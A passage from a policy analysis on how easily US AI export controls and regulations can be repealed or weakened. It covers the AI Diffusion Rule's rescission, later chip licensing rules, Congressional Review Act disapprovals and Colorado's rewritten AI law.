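The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the delay was meant to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also put the first deadline almost four months into the next president's term.

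On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected to the burden on American companies and to the diplomatic harm of giving dozens of countries second-tier status. It promised to formalize the rescission later and write a replacement. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rescission as only "initiated", since the rule was still legally in force.

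The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS renamed the project "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" in the government's list of planned rules (BIS, 2025), but did not publish the rescission. Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In November the administration repealed most of the Diffusion Rule through a new interim final rule, which came into force on the 19th.

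During those 18 months, the country groups and limits remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of agency rules. Companies knew that BIS would not enforce them, but some provisions had restated older guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about whether those provisions still applied. BIS eventually clarified that some of its earlier chip controls still applied.

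The three tests of durability give very different results for this rule. Its text lasted about 22 months, longer than Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked after less than 15. But BIS acknowledged in the November rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule's effect on behavior is harder to judge because companies never had to comply. Some probably prepared for the May deadline, and most of that work would have lost its value when BIS canceled the rule. What happened without the rule is better evidence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies. CSIS analysts had expected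 the Diffusion Rule to prevent most of these rentals. But the rentals began before 2025 and BIS might have struggled to police them, so it is unclear how many the rule would have stopped.

### Reversal by licensing decision

The administration also changed chip policy while leaving most of the rules in place. A license requirement only obliges a company to ask for permission, and officials decide how often to grant it. BIS had presumed it would refuse licenses to send advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones. The revision put into effect the H200 decision that the administration had announced in December 2025, and it applied from 15 January 2026, the day BIS published it.

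Applicants had to show that sales to China would not cause shortages for American customers or take manufacturing capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers. The terms published in the Federal Register also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States.

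The list of controlled chips barely changed, and a Chinese company still needed a license for the same chips as before. But Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China by May 2026. Because an H200 has the same TPP as an H100, those chips came to roughly 18 times the three-year limit that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as India, if the AMD chips among them were of similar power.

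None of these chips had shipped by then, long after the policy had reversed. Licensing decisions can still have lasting effects, because BIS can revoke a license but cannot retrieve chips that have already reached China. A president who tightens export controls by mistake can approve the sales later, at some cost to the companies, but one who loosens them by mistake may be unable to correct the error. This is a reason to value easy reversal less when a policy releases something than when it holds something back. Supporters of bills that would write chip limits into law want to take part of this decision away from the president.

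### What the November rule dropped, kept and added

In November 2026, BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule's limits on countries and replaced them with narrower controls on the companies that use the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describe the changes in detail.

| Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|
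| Country groups and limits | License requirement for China and other countries that needed one earlier | License requirement for chips in data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies |
| Control on model weights | License exception for chip manufacturing | License requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions |
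| Exceptions for allies and small orders | Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology | Monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in the first five of those countries |
| Special approvals for data center operators | General approval program for trusted buyers | Tighter checks by the factories that make and package advanced chips |

The control on remote access applies when a data center, or several that work as one, gives companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, less than half what a buyer could have ordered without a license under the Diffusion Rule. The control also covers data centers that American companies own abroad. A seller has to find out who the data center's customers are and who controls them, and if the operator won't provide enough information, BIS presumes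 that the seller knew of the violation. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the exporter reports it.

The new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule in some ways, though the same administration had dismissed the older rule as burdensome. It targets Chinese users wherever they rent computing power, but sets no numerical limit for most countries. Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls on China since 2022, despite the reversals.

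The administration no longer has a general export control on frontier model weights, even an unenforced one. It was still able to use export powers to restrict access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a company could have read the Diffusion Rule in advance and worked out which models it covered, whereas Anthropic got its directive after its models were already in use.

### Whether the law covers remote access

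Lawyers doubt the legal basis for the control on rented computing power because the Export Control Reform Act deals with exporting goods, software and technology, re-exporting them and transferring them within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia receives only the results of its computations, not the chips. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service its regulations did not cover, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

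WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to chips that foreigners use through the cloud, apparently believing that it needed a new law. Congress has not enacted the bill. Someone challenging the rule in court could ask why BIS wanted Congress to grant a power it now claims it already had.

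BIS can reasonably defend part of the rule. The rule requires a license for the chips, and the government has long refused exports because of what a buyer plans to do with them. If an American seller knows that a data center in Malaysia will serve a Chinese AI company, blocking the sale looks much like ordinary export control. The Act also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS relies on a similar idea when it requires a license from an operator that already has the chips and then starts renting them to Chinese customers.

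BIS's legal position is weakest against data centers that were already serving Chinese customers when the rule came out. It has given them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator that carries on as before has not exported or transferred anything, and may not have changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. BIS can still cut such an operator off from future chips, and for a data center business that threat may be as effective as a clear legal duty.

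Since October 2023, BIS rules have required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or Macau. BIS now says this phrase has always covered Chinese companies that bought chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable, and many data center operators understood the law differently. Companies that relied on the agency's silence, or on its earlier advice about cloud services, could now face penalties. Counts of repealed rules do not capture this kind of instability, because BIS changed its reading of the text without changing the wording.

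If a court ruled that the Act does not reach remote access, the decision would bind later presidents too, unlike an ordinary reversal, after which the next administration can use the same power again. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, and no later president can impose tariffs under that law unless Congress changes it. A president who uses an old statute aggressively therefore risks a ruling that takes the power away from later presidents as well, and may benefit from leaving the statute's limits untested.

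### Why the rule was easy to undo

The Export Control Reform Act's exemption from notice and comment covers repealing a rule as well as adopting one. The exemption let the Biden administration issue the Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office, and let the Trump administration repeal it through another interim final rule, with comments open until 19 January 2027, two months after the repeal took effect.

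The exemption also covers the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets people sue over an agency's actions. A company that had spent money preparing for the Diffusion Rule therefore could not ask a court to review whether BIS had good reasons for the repeal, as it could with most rules. Challengers generally have to argue that an export control violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the agency's authority, and courts rarely accept the second argument. A company that BIS tries to punish can also dispute the agency's authority as a defense, but many exporters would rather not be the test case because they need licenses from BIS.

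This may also have helped the November rule. Its legal weaknesses matter less if few people can sue and those few depend on the goodwill of BIS.

But the exemption does not explain why the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, because the administration kept another rule that was just as easy to cancel. BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule within days of the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, also as an interim final rule under the same Act. It requires chip factories to check that their customers are not secretly designing chips for Chinese companies. The administration tightened it in November 2026. The rule also seems to have changed behavior, since the CSIS analysts cite reports that manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC had stopped shipping orders packaged at facilities in China, even when an approved company did the packaging.

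The difference was probably political. The Diffusion Rule limited Nvidia's sales in most of the world and annoyed friendly governments, while the due diligence rule mostly burdened foreign factories and Chinese chip designers. This suggests that a measure's opponents affect how long it lasts more than its legal form does, although one pair of rules is weak evidence.

Politics also explains the timing of the replacement better than procedure does. The Export Control Reform Act did not prevent BIS from repealing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but officials disagreed about what should replace it. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule came out days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned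 amid the Megaspeed scandal, and a new Congress was about to start questioning chip exports. Once BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, its opponents had little reason to press for formal repeal.

### What it takes to repeal an ordinary rule

Most agencies have to do much more to repeal a rule. They must examine the evidence, consider the obvious alternatives and explain their choice. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration dropped the requirement in 1981, before it took effect, reasoning that most carmakers would install automatic belts and that drivers would detach them. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was unlawful. Even if the belts were useless, the department had given no reason for not requiring airbags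 alone.

The Court later made clear that this does not lock in old policies. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) arose after the Federal Communications Commission started penalizing broadcasters for isolated swear words that it had previously tolerated. The Court said that an agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one. The agency needs good reasons for the change, and it must explain itself more fully only if the new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

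In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), which blocked the end of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, the Court applied the same approach to a program that had never gone through notice and comment. Officials had not considered ending the program's work permits while keeping its protection from deportation. They also could not justify their decision with better reasons they gave later.

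Under these rules, the May 2025 press release would have been much riskier. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the Environmental Protection Agency could not suspend a methane rule for 90 days while reconsidering it. BIS might have argued that it was only choosing not to enforce its rule, since courts usually leave enforcement choices to agencies. But two days before compliance was due, it had announced a general refusal to apply the entire rule, and a court could well have treated that as a repeal without the required steps.

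The Clean Power Plan shows how slow an ordinary repeal can be. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and the Supreme Court put them on hold in early 2016. The first Trump administration proposed repealing them in October 2017 and completed the repeal in June 2019. An appeals court threw out the repeal in January 2021, and the Supreme Court overturned that decision in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The legal fight lasted nearly seven years. The repeal procedure delayed the rule's removal, but power companies never had to comply with its limits.

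The procedure for making a frontier AI rule, and whether the rule could be challenged under the Administrative Procedure Act, would depend on the statute that supported it. Biden's proposed reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which requires agencies to allow at least 30 days for comments and lets them waive this only for temporary rules in urgent circumstances. Unlike the export control law, the Defense Production Act does not exempt agencies from lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act.

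| | Export control rule | Defense Production Act rule | Ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency take comments before repealing it? | No | Yes, for at least 30 days, except in urgent cases | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Can opponents sue over the agency's reasons? | Generally not | Yes | Yes |

If Commerce had finished the reporting rule in time, the Trump administration would have needed a short comment period and a defensible explanation to repeal it. That is modest protection, but more than the Diffusion Rule had. The developers who had to send the reports would have had little reason to sue over the repeal, and a group that wanted the reports to continue might have struggled to show that losing them caused it a harm courts recognize.

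### How rollbacks have fared in court

The first Trump administration often lost when it tried to undo rules. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research center at New York University's law school, tracked roughly 250 lawsuits over that administration's agency policies. In nearly four out of five, the agency lost or withdrew the policy after being sued. Earlier studies had found that agencies win about 70% of the time.

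Many of the losses came from avoidable mistakes. Agencies postponed rules without taking comments, ignored evidence they had relied on a few years earlier, or misread the statute. Haste also hurt them, because an agency that wants to finish a repeal in a few months has little time to rebuild the scientific or economic case for it.

The count exaggerates how safe a typical rule is from repeal. It covers only policies that someone challenged, and opponents tend to pick the weakest ones and the most favorable courts. It includes new policies as well as repeals, and it treats a withdrawal as a defeat even if the agency soon tried again. A repeal that nobody challenges is just as effective as one that a court upholds. For frontier AI, much would depend on whether anyone had the right to sue and a reason to.

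Losing in court may also only delay a repeal. In June 2021 the Biden administration ended a Trump policy that made many asylum seekers wait in Mexico. A federal judge in Texas ordered it to restart the policy, partly because officials had not considered its benefits. The administration issued a longer explanation for the repeal that October, the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in June 2022, and the repeal went ahead.

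### Repeal without comment

President Trump has tried to shorten the process in his second term. In February 2025 he ordered agencies to look for unlawful regulations. On 9 April he directed them in a memorandum to start repealing such rules, judging them by ten Supreme Court decisions that include *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia v. EPA*. Agencies were to skip notice and comment where the "good cause" exception allowed it. He argued that keeping an unlawful rule in force is contrary to the public interest, so an agency has good cause to remove it immediately.

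Notice and comment gives people a chance to argue that the rule is lawful, and the memorandum would let officials decide that question before hearing from them. Courts have usually read the exception narrowly, so a repeal on this basis makes a lawsuit more likely. The repeal could still work for a time, since companies can stop complying while the case proceeds.

The memorandum makes the legal basis of a rule more important to its survival. A hostile administration would have little ground to call a rule unlawful if it applies an old statute in an obvious way, but would have a ready argument against one that stretches the statute to cover a new technology, as the most ambitious uses of existing authority over frontier AI would. A reporting duty under the Defense Production Act would be somewhat safer than a licensing scheme for models, because the Act expressly lets the president collect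 information. The Act's own rulemaking procedure would also apply, and it can be waived only for temporary rules in urgent circumstances, so a later administration that simply disliked the reports would still have to propose the repeal and wait 30 days for comments.

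## Congressional Review Act disapprovals

Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule with a resolution that needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. This spares a new administration from proposing a repeal, taking comments and defending its reasons in court. Congress has canceled 43 rules this way, most of them issued in the last months of a presidency before the other party took over. None concerned AI, but a frontier AI rule finished late in a president's term could be canceled the same way, and the agency could not easily bring it back.

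### From submission to signature

An agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) explains that this duty covers interim final rules and can cover guidance documents and policy memoranda that never went through notice and comment. The CRA does not cover actions by the president, so Congress could not have used it against Executive Order 14110.

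"Major" rules, which include those likely to have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, generally cannot take effect for 60 days. According to an April 2026 GAO report, some of the law's sponsors wanted Congress to be able to cancel such a rule before companies spent heavily to comply. A reporting rule for a handful of AI developers would probably not count as major.

Once Congress has received a rule and the Federal Register has published it, a cancellation goes through these steps:

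1. Within 60 days, a member of either house introduces a resolution of disapproval, using one sentence of fixed wording. Weekends and holidays count towards the 60 days, but long formal adjournments do not.
2. A Senate committee considers the resolution but cannot amend it. After 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to take it out of the committee's hands.
3. Any senator can then ask the Senate to take it up. Senators can debate it for at most 10 hours, cannot amend it, and decide by simple majority. They have 60 days of Senate session to do this, which usually means three or four months.
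4. The House votes under its ordinary procedures, which let the majority party control what reaches the floor. Either house can go first.
5. The president signs the resolution or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

The CRA is powerful because Senate opponents cannot filibuster a disapproval resolution and force supporters to find 60 votes. The resolution also cannot be amended, so Congress cannot use the CRA to strike out one disputed part of a rule and keep the rest.

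The CRA includes a look-back window to stop administrations from avoiding this review by submitting rules just before Congress adjourns. If an agency submits a rule when fewer than 60 working days remain in either house's annual session, the full review periods start again in the next session, on each house's 15th working day. In 2024 the window opened on 16 August, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congressional Review Act (CRA) Window Exploratory Dashboard*. The Senate's review period restarted on 24 January 2025 and ended in early May, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers may reset the Congressional Review Act clock to reverse EPA waivers* (2025).

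The look-back matters most after an election that changes the party in the White House, because presidents almost never sign resolutions repealing their own administration's rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists one resolution that Trump vetoed in 2020 and 11 that Biden vetoed in 2023 and 2024.

### The 43 rules

The Congressional Research Service counts disapprovals by Congress, up to 1 October 2026. The examples come from GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*.

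| Congress | Rules canceled | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 1 | Workplace rules to prevent strain injuries |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Broadband privacy, protection of streams from mining, school accountability |
| 2021–2022 | 3 | A loosening of methane limits, a rule on bank lending partnerships |
| 2025–2026 | 23 | Overdraft fees, appliance efficiency, oil and gas leasing in Alaska |

Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, so the chance that Congress will cancel any particular one is tiny. A controversial rule from a president's last months is much more likely to be canceled if the other party wins the White House and both houses of Congress. The new majority still has to choose which rules to cancel, since each resolution can take up to 10 hours of Senate debate. Democrats held both houses and the presidency in 2021 and canceled only three of Trump's rules.

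The 2025–2026 total is the highest so far, partly because Republicans found ways around the time limits. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz 2026) lists 22 disapprovals from that year and describes how each rule reached Congress. Agencies had submitted 13 of the rules in the normal way. The Biden administration had not submitted six others, all plans for managing or leasing federal land, because it did not consider them rules. Republicans asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which concluded that they were. By custom, the Senate counts its time limit from the date the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, prints such an opinion. The oldest of the six plans dated from April 2022, more than two years before the look-back window opened.

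The remaining three were the most disputed. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. The Biden administration granted waivers that let the state require rising sales of zero-emission cars and trucks and lower pollution from heavy engines. GAO had concluded in 2023 that such waivers were not rules, but in February 2025 the Trump administration submitted three of them to Congress as rules. GAO repeated its view, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agreed.

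Senate Republicans went ahead, first using a resolution about hydrogen vehicles to vote on the procedural objections, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. Trump signed the three disapprovals on 12 June 2025. His officials have since submitted six more California waivers to Congress, going back to 2009, but neither house had voted on them by September 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). That article, co-written by Richard Revesz, who led the White House's regulatory review office under Biden, warns that overriding the parliamentarian weakens the filibuster.

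The waiver votes make it harder to predict what the CRA covers. If a Senate majority can treat a decision about one state's standards as a rule, a later majority could try the same with an agency's decision about one AI developer.

Through the GAO route, Congress can cancel informal guidance years after an agency issues it. In 2018 it canceled a five-year-old consumer finance bulletin on car loans, which it could do because the agency had never submitted the bulletin. According to The Regulatory Review, there is no clear limit on how far back Congress could go, short of 1996. If an agency published testing guidance for frontier models without submitting it to Congress, the guidance would therefore stay open to cancellation indefinitely, whereas submitting it would start a time limit on cancellation.

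### "Substantially the same"

When the president signs a disapproval, the rule loses effect at once and is legally treated as if it had never taken effect. The agency also cannot reissue it "in substantially the same form", or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorizes it.

A disapproval is itself a statute, so a later president cannot lift its ban on substantially similar rules. Congress can impose the ban with simple majorities, but lifting it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. The 2000 workplace rule on strain injuries shows how long the effect can last. Congress canceled it in March 2001, and the Labor Department has not issued a general standard on these injuries since, though politics may explain that as well as the ban does.

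A disapproval under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) weakens the argument that rules under existing authority are easy to correct. An agency can normally drop a rule, learn from the experience and try again. After a disapproval, the new rule cannot be "substantially the same", and because the CRA does not define that phrase, it is unclear how different the rule must be. A narrow reading would let the agency return to the subject if it changed important details, while a broad reading would forbid any rule with the same aim and a similar method.

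The law's sponsors suggested that agencies could look at what members of Congress said about a rule when they canceled it. In a 2025 floor statement, for example, Senator Mike Lee of Utah said that the Bureau of Land Management could write new land plans after Congress canceled three of its old ones, provided the new plans allowed a proper mix of uses. A statement like this helps an agency that wants to do what the majority wanted, but it is of little use to one that still believes in the original rule.

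Two agencies replaced canceled rules with versions closer to what the majority in Congress wanted. In 2017 Congress canceled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose payments to governments. An older law still required the commission to have such a rule, so it adopted a looser one in 2020. Congress also canceled a Labor Department rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits, and the department's 2019 replacement gave states more freedom to test. Neither case shows whether an agency could adopt a rule close to the original.

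The Federal Communications Commission's 2016 broadband privacy rule, which Congress canceled in 2017, included a duty to report data breaches. In December 2023 the commission adopted new breach-reporting duties, and industry groups sued, arguing that these revived part of the canceled rule. In August 2025 a federal appeals court panel upheld the new duties two to one, reasoning that the canceled rule as a whole had covered much more.

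If other courts follow that approach, an agency could bring back one piece of a broad canceled rule but would struggle to bring back a narrow rule, such as a stand-alone reporting rule for AI developers.

The Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts that have examined this provision read it broadly, but the Congressional Research Service finds it particularly uncertain whether it stops a court from comparing a new rule with a canceled one. If it does, an agency could reissue a canceled rule, and opponents would have to go back to Congress.

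The Act's ban on reissuing a disapproved rule can also protect strict regulations. In September 2020 the Trump administration removed federal limits on methane from new oil and gas facilities. Congress canceled that change in June 2021, which restored the limits and barred the Environmental Protection Agency from removing them again in substantially the same way. A new Congress could likewise restore a frontier AI rule that an administration had repealed in its final months, which would make a later repeal harder.

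### A reporting rule in 2027 or 2028

Suppose the Commerce Department adopts a quarterly reporting rule for AI developers, like the one it proposed in 2024 but never finalized, and sends it to Congress at the start of October 2028. Suppose also that Congress has kept the Defense Production Act, the rule's legal basis, in force.

The look-back window will probably have opened by then. If Congress follows a calendar like 2024's, it will open around the middle of August 2028. Nobody can know the exact date in advance, because the count runs backwards from the last day of the session.

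The Congress sitting in October 2028 could cancel the rule only if Trump signed a resolution against his own administration or two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. The rule would be at greater risk after the November election, because the review periods would restart in late January or early February 2029, when a new president would be in office. Members could introduce resolutions until about the end of March, and the Senate could use its fast-track procedure until early or mid May. If everyone voted, 218 members of the House and 51 senators (or 50 and the vice president) could cancel the rule with the new president's agreement.

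The result would depend on who had won the election. A Republican president who considered the rule a burden could cancel it within months if Republicans held both houses. If Democrats controlled either house, the rule would probably survive. A Democratic president who thought the rule too weak would have a reason not to use the CRA, because its ban on substantially similar rules might block a stronger version. Amending the rule would take longer but avoid that risk.

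After a disapproval, Commerce would keep the reports it had already received and probably could not penalize a company for having failed to send one. It would still have some ways to get information:

- It could write to named developers individually under the Defense Production Act. The CRA does not cover rules addressed to particular companies, or orders that are not rules at all. The Senate's treatment of the California waivers makes this less certain than it used to be.
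- It could issue a rule that worked differently, for example one that applied to models with dangerous cyber abilities, whatever computation they took to train, and required a report before release instead of every quarter. Companies that disliked it would argue that it was substantially the same.
- It could ask for voluntary reports, as its testing center already does.
- It could ask Congress for specific authority, perhaps in the next renewal of the Defense Production Act.

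If Commerce submits the same rule in early April 2027, the Senate's fast-track period will end that summer, well before the look-back window for 2027 opens. The new Democratic majorities are unlikely to want to cancel the rule. The 44 Republican senators could force a vote, but they would need Democratic votes to pass a disapproval resolution and then Trump's signature. By 2029 the CRA would no longer apply to the rule, and a hostile administration would have to repeal it by ordinary rulemaking.

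| | Submitted in April 2027 | Submitted in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review period restart for a new president? | No | Yes, from about late January to May 2029 |
| Who would have to sign a disapproval? | Trump, whose administration issued the rule | His successor |
| What does a hostile administration need in 2029? | A new rulemaking and a defensible explanation | Simple majorities in both houses |
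| Could a later administration reissue the rule? | Yes, by ordinary rulemaking | Only in a substantially different form, or with a new law |

Finishing the same rule eighteen months later would therefore greatly change its risk of disapproval, even under the same statute. A rule finished in autumn 2027 would face a risk between the two, because it would get a second review period in spring 2028 but Trump would still be president.

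Commerce proposed Biden's reporting rule nearly four weeks after the 2024 lookback window had opened, so the new Republican Congress could have disapproved any final version. To avoid that, Commerce would have had to finish the rule within nine and a half months of Biden's order.

### GAO and the chip press release

Under the CRA, GAO also issued the only formal ruling on the Trump administration's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether Commerce's May 2025 press release was itself a rule, and so should have been sent to Congress before it could take effect. GAO asked Commerce for its legal views in December, received them on 30 January 2026 and published its decision on 12 May 2026.

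Commerce had announced that it planned to repeal the rule and had instructed its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. GAO considered the two separately in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It agreed with Commerce that Congress could not yet review the planned repeal, because the department had not taken any of the steps that a repeal requires.

GAO concluded that the instruction not to enforce the chip rule was itself a rule under the CRA, which uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition. The instruction met each part of that definition because it was an agency statement, applied to everyone the chip rule covered, concerned future conduct, and put a policy into effect.

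Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step, citing a court test under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone can sue, not what Congress can review. GAO also found that the instruction was not provisional, because Commerce had told its staff not to apply the rule and had not asked for comments or published a draft.

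Commerce also claimed that it was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. This was its best argument, because the CRA exempts internal agency procedures that do not substantially affect anyone outside the agency, and GAO had previously applied that exemption to some enforcement changes. In 2024, for example, GAO considered a 12-month period in which the Education Department did not treat student borrowers who missed payments as in default. GAO held that the borrowers' obligations had not changed, because they still owed the money and interest still built up.

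The chip policy had no end date and set aside the whole rule, including its license requirements, reporting duties and new exceptions. GAO compared it with a January 2026 decision about a regulator that had used a press statement to end credit unions' duty to report income from overdraft fees. GAO had found that the statement changed the credit unions' obligations. It also quoted Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the instruction was an internal matter.

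GAO's decision had little immediate force. The office cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and the bar on judicial review would probably have defeated a lawsuit based on the failure to submit the press release. The law firm Pillsbury nevertheless advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule. The government has five years to pursue an export control violation, so a later administration could in theory have penalized sales made while officials were ignoring the rule. Companies could have argued that they relied on the press release.

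The decision also gives officials a reason to say less about enforcement. If an administration announces that it will not enforce a rule at all, Congress can review that announcement. If it opens no investigations but never announces the policy, GAO would have much less to examine, and companies would not know whether to expect enforcement.

On 18 May Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026), which by Senate custom opened the period for a fast-track vote. No resolution against the press release appears to have followed. In July she instead used the export control law to demand documents from Commerce about loopholes she attributed to its attempt to drop the Diffusion Rule, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She had already introduced a CRA resolution against another Commerce action in March, the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), which opposed a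 one-year suspension of export restrictions on companies affiliated with blacklisted firms.

A resolution on the press release would have been symbolic at most. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it, and even a successful one could not have made officials investigate anyone. Other attempts by Democrats have had little effect. The Regulatory Review reports that by September 2026, GAO had agreed with Democrats that seven unsubmitted Trump administration actions were rules. Democrats or an allied independent had introduced resolutions against four of them, and the only one to reach a vote failed 50 to 50 in the Senate.

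The Regulatory Review argues that Democrats should have waited, because each GAO opinion starts a time limit that expires while Trump can still veto a disapproval. That is good advice for policies that will still matter in 2029, but it is less relevant to the chip press release, which lost its purpose when BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

### Why Commerce could write new chip controls

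Congress never disapproved the Diffusion Rule, though it had the chance. In May 2025 it canceled a National Park Service rule on vehicles in the Glen Canyon recreation area, published two days before the Diffusion Rule appeared that January. The Senate also voted to cancel a vehicle safety rule published two days after the Diffusion Rule. Republicans controlled both houses, and Trump would presumably have signed a resolution against a policy his officials called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

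They may have avoided a disapproval because it would have put the promised replacement at risk. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for some of the same countries as the Diffusion Rule did, so an exporter could have argued that the two were "substantially the same." BIS could have pointed to the large differences between them, but the defense of its most important chip rule would have depended on a phrase that no court has clearly defined.

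The Diffusion Rule's supporters lost the rule, but Congress did not disapprove it under the CRA, so BIS can still write another using its existing powers under the Export Control Reform Act. A president who takes office in 2029 could use those powers to bring back country limits, or the control on model weights, without asking Congress. A CRA disapproval would probably have prevented this.

Congress could use the same procedure against the November rule. BIS issued it well inside the look-back window, so if BIS has submitted it properly, the Congress that meets in January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both houses, will get a new period to review it. But Congress would again have to accept or reject the whole rule. A disapproval would cancel the new limits on remote access and undo the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, which this administration has never enforced. Trump could also veto the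 resolution.

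## How statutes are rewritten, delayed or left unenforced

Politicians can weaken a statute without repealing it, even though a president cannot revoke one by signing an order and the Congressional Review Act applies only to agency rules. They can rewrite or postpone it before companies have to comply, decline to enforce it, exempt most of the companies it covers, or let it expire. Governments have done all of these in the past few years, and two of the cases involved AI laws.

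### Colorado rewrote its AI law before it started

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI used in decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a mortgage or medical treatment, and did not single out frontier models. It required companies that built or used these "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess each system's effects and manage its risks. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement* notes that AI companies, and Polis himself, soon complained that the law went too far.

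The duties were to take effect on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers tried to revise them in a special session in August 2025, could not agree, and delayed the duties to 30 June 2026. A task force that Polis had convened then spent about six months working out a replacement, according to Colorado House Democrats.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to change what its Grok model said. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It objected that Colorado was making companies prevent unintended racial and sex disparities while exempting tools designed to increase diversity. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2026), the federal government had not previously tried to strike down a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 order.

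Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement without deciding whether the law was constitutional. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI and the state had jointly requested the pause. Colorado's attorney general had no plans to enforce the law before writing rules for it, so the state gave up little by agreeing.

Senators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May, and the House passed it 57 to 6 two days later (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

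| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Assessing the system | Impact assessments and a risk management program | Not required |
| Telling people | Notice of AI-assisted decisions | Notice beforehand, and an explanation within 30 days of an unfavorable decision |
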